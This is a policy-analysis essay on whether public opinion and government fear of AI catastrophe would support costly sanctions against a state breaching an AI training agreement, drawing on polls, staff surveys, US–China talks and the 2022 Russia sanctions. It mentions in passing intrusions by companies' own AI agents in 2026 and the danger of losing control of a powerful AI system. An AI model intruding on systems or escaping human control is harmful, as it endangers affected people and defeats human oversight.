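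People may also worry about a danger without wanting politicians to put it first. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Saying that these voters "don't care", as Jain's title does, goes too far, because some may think the danger is distant or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. The poll also predates the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

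Anyone who wants to build a coalition around safety can take some encouragement from Americans' priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Emphasizing human control would probably appeal to more Americans than emphasizing rivalry with China, although Republicans care more about the rivalry than Democrats do.

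### What AI company staff and experts expect

Staff at AI companies expect much more of AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys that Anthropic carried out in August, in which 91 per cent of the company's staff and 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, but only 5 per cent of American workers said this about their own jobs.

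These questions measured expectations about capability rather than fear. The gap still matters for enforcement because AI company staff would be among the first to understand why a particular training run was dangerous, but ordinary voters would bear most of the cost of sanctions. In 2022, people didn't need such expertise to see why an invasion was a threat.

However, the two groups didn't seem to reason differently. They had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the same holds for catastrophic risk, a convincing demonstration of new capabilities could bring the public much closer to the staff's view.

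But people who expect more from AI do not necessarily fear it more. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73 per cent of AI experts were positive about its effect on jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the American public. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 per cent. Anthropic's economists also used the survey answers to estimate American economic growth in 2030, with a median of 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public. A government that shared the staff's expectations might see more danger in a violation, but it would also see more to gain from using the resulting model.

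### What governments have said

The American and Chinese governments have acknowledged that AI is dangerous without agreeing on what they would not tolerate. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Yet concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders then set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

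The term "super intelligence" in the name of the talks suggests more alarm than the two governments' statements do. It is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement calls the talks an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both statements describe the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The two countries' new safety channel may be more useful, because one government could use it to ask the other about an alarm before making an accusation.

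*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but that neither side has explained how this would work. None of this sets a shared limit on AI training, whereas in 2022 governments could appeal to a decades-old rule against conquest.

### The case for a costly coalition

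Opinion before a shock can be a poor guide to policy afterwards. Many European officials doubted until the last moment that Russia would invade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. Germany had been hesitant in January, but within three days of the invasion it had dropped its refusal to send Ukraine weapons, and Scholz had announced a €100 billion fund for the German armed forces.

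A serious AI incident might cause a similar reversal. Many people already think AI could be catastrophic but don't treat it as urgent, and an incident could change that. The events of 2026 give this argument only modest support. The calls for a slowdown and the US–Chinese dialogue came soon after the intrusions by AI agents, but Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. Perhaps the incidents were too mild, or too remote from most people's lives, to have the effect an attack would.

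AI could also threaten the countries imposing sanctions more directly than the war did. Most people in the countries that sanctioned Russia were in no immediate danger of invasion, but losing control of a powerful AI system could harm every country. In the illustration of a chip cut-off, a coalition producing $20 trillion a year lost up to $470 billion in the second year. If a catastrophe would destroy ten years of the coalition's output, worth $200 trillion, reducing the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would justify that loss. People could therefore support expensive sanctions even if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

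Finally, today's polls were taken without a strict agreement in place. Governments that had signed one would already have given something up to reduce the danger, so they would probably fear it more than they do now. They would also have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, and they might have inspectors to detect one. This is a better argument than the analogy with 2022 because it doesn't require a frightening accident first. It is weaker if governments signed mainly to slow down a rival, or if years without an incident made them complacent.

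### The case against

Even the invasion did not persuade Germany to give up Russian gas, although the culprit was obvious and the victims were nearby. A government that balked at the cost of doing so in 2022 would have to be much more afraid, or have much cheaper sanctions available, to act on disputed evidence about a data centre. Governments also kept getting new reasons to act as the invasion went on, such as the killings in Bucha. A training run might produce no new evidence for months, while the cost of the sanctions kept rising.

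The evidence might also arrive too late. A violation can look like a technical breach until it hurts someone, and if it causes a catastrophe, there may be no coalition left that can respond. An incident would have the effect that the invasion did only if it were grave enough to frighten people, limited enough to leave time to act, and traceable to a government. The intrusions of 2026 involved companies' own agents, so they gave people a reason to regulate those companies rather than punish a state.

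Governments might disagree about the danger even if they agreed on the facts. German voters seem less worried about extinction than French voters, and American parties differ enough that an election could change Washington's willingness to accept economic losses. Fear does not always lead people to favour restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in which those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The survey can't establish why, but some people may want their own country to have such weapons because they fear what others will do with them. A coalition based on fear of a rival's advantage would mainly attract the violator's rivals, while one based on fear of catastrophe could also attract its allies.

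Some governments might want the violator's technology. Russia could offer Germany only more of the gas that Germany had bought before, whereas a violator might offer a model better than anything else available. If the model added one percentage point of growth to a €4 trillion economy, about the size of Germany's in 2022, it would be worth €40 billion in the first year. Turning it down would double the cost of the €40 billion sanctions in the earlier example, and so double the stake needed to justify them. A more capable model would be more tempting, and may also be more dangerous.
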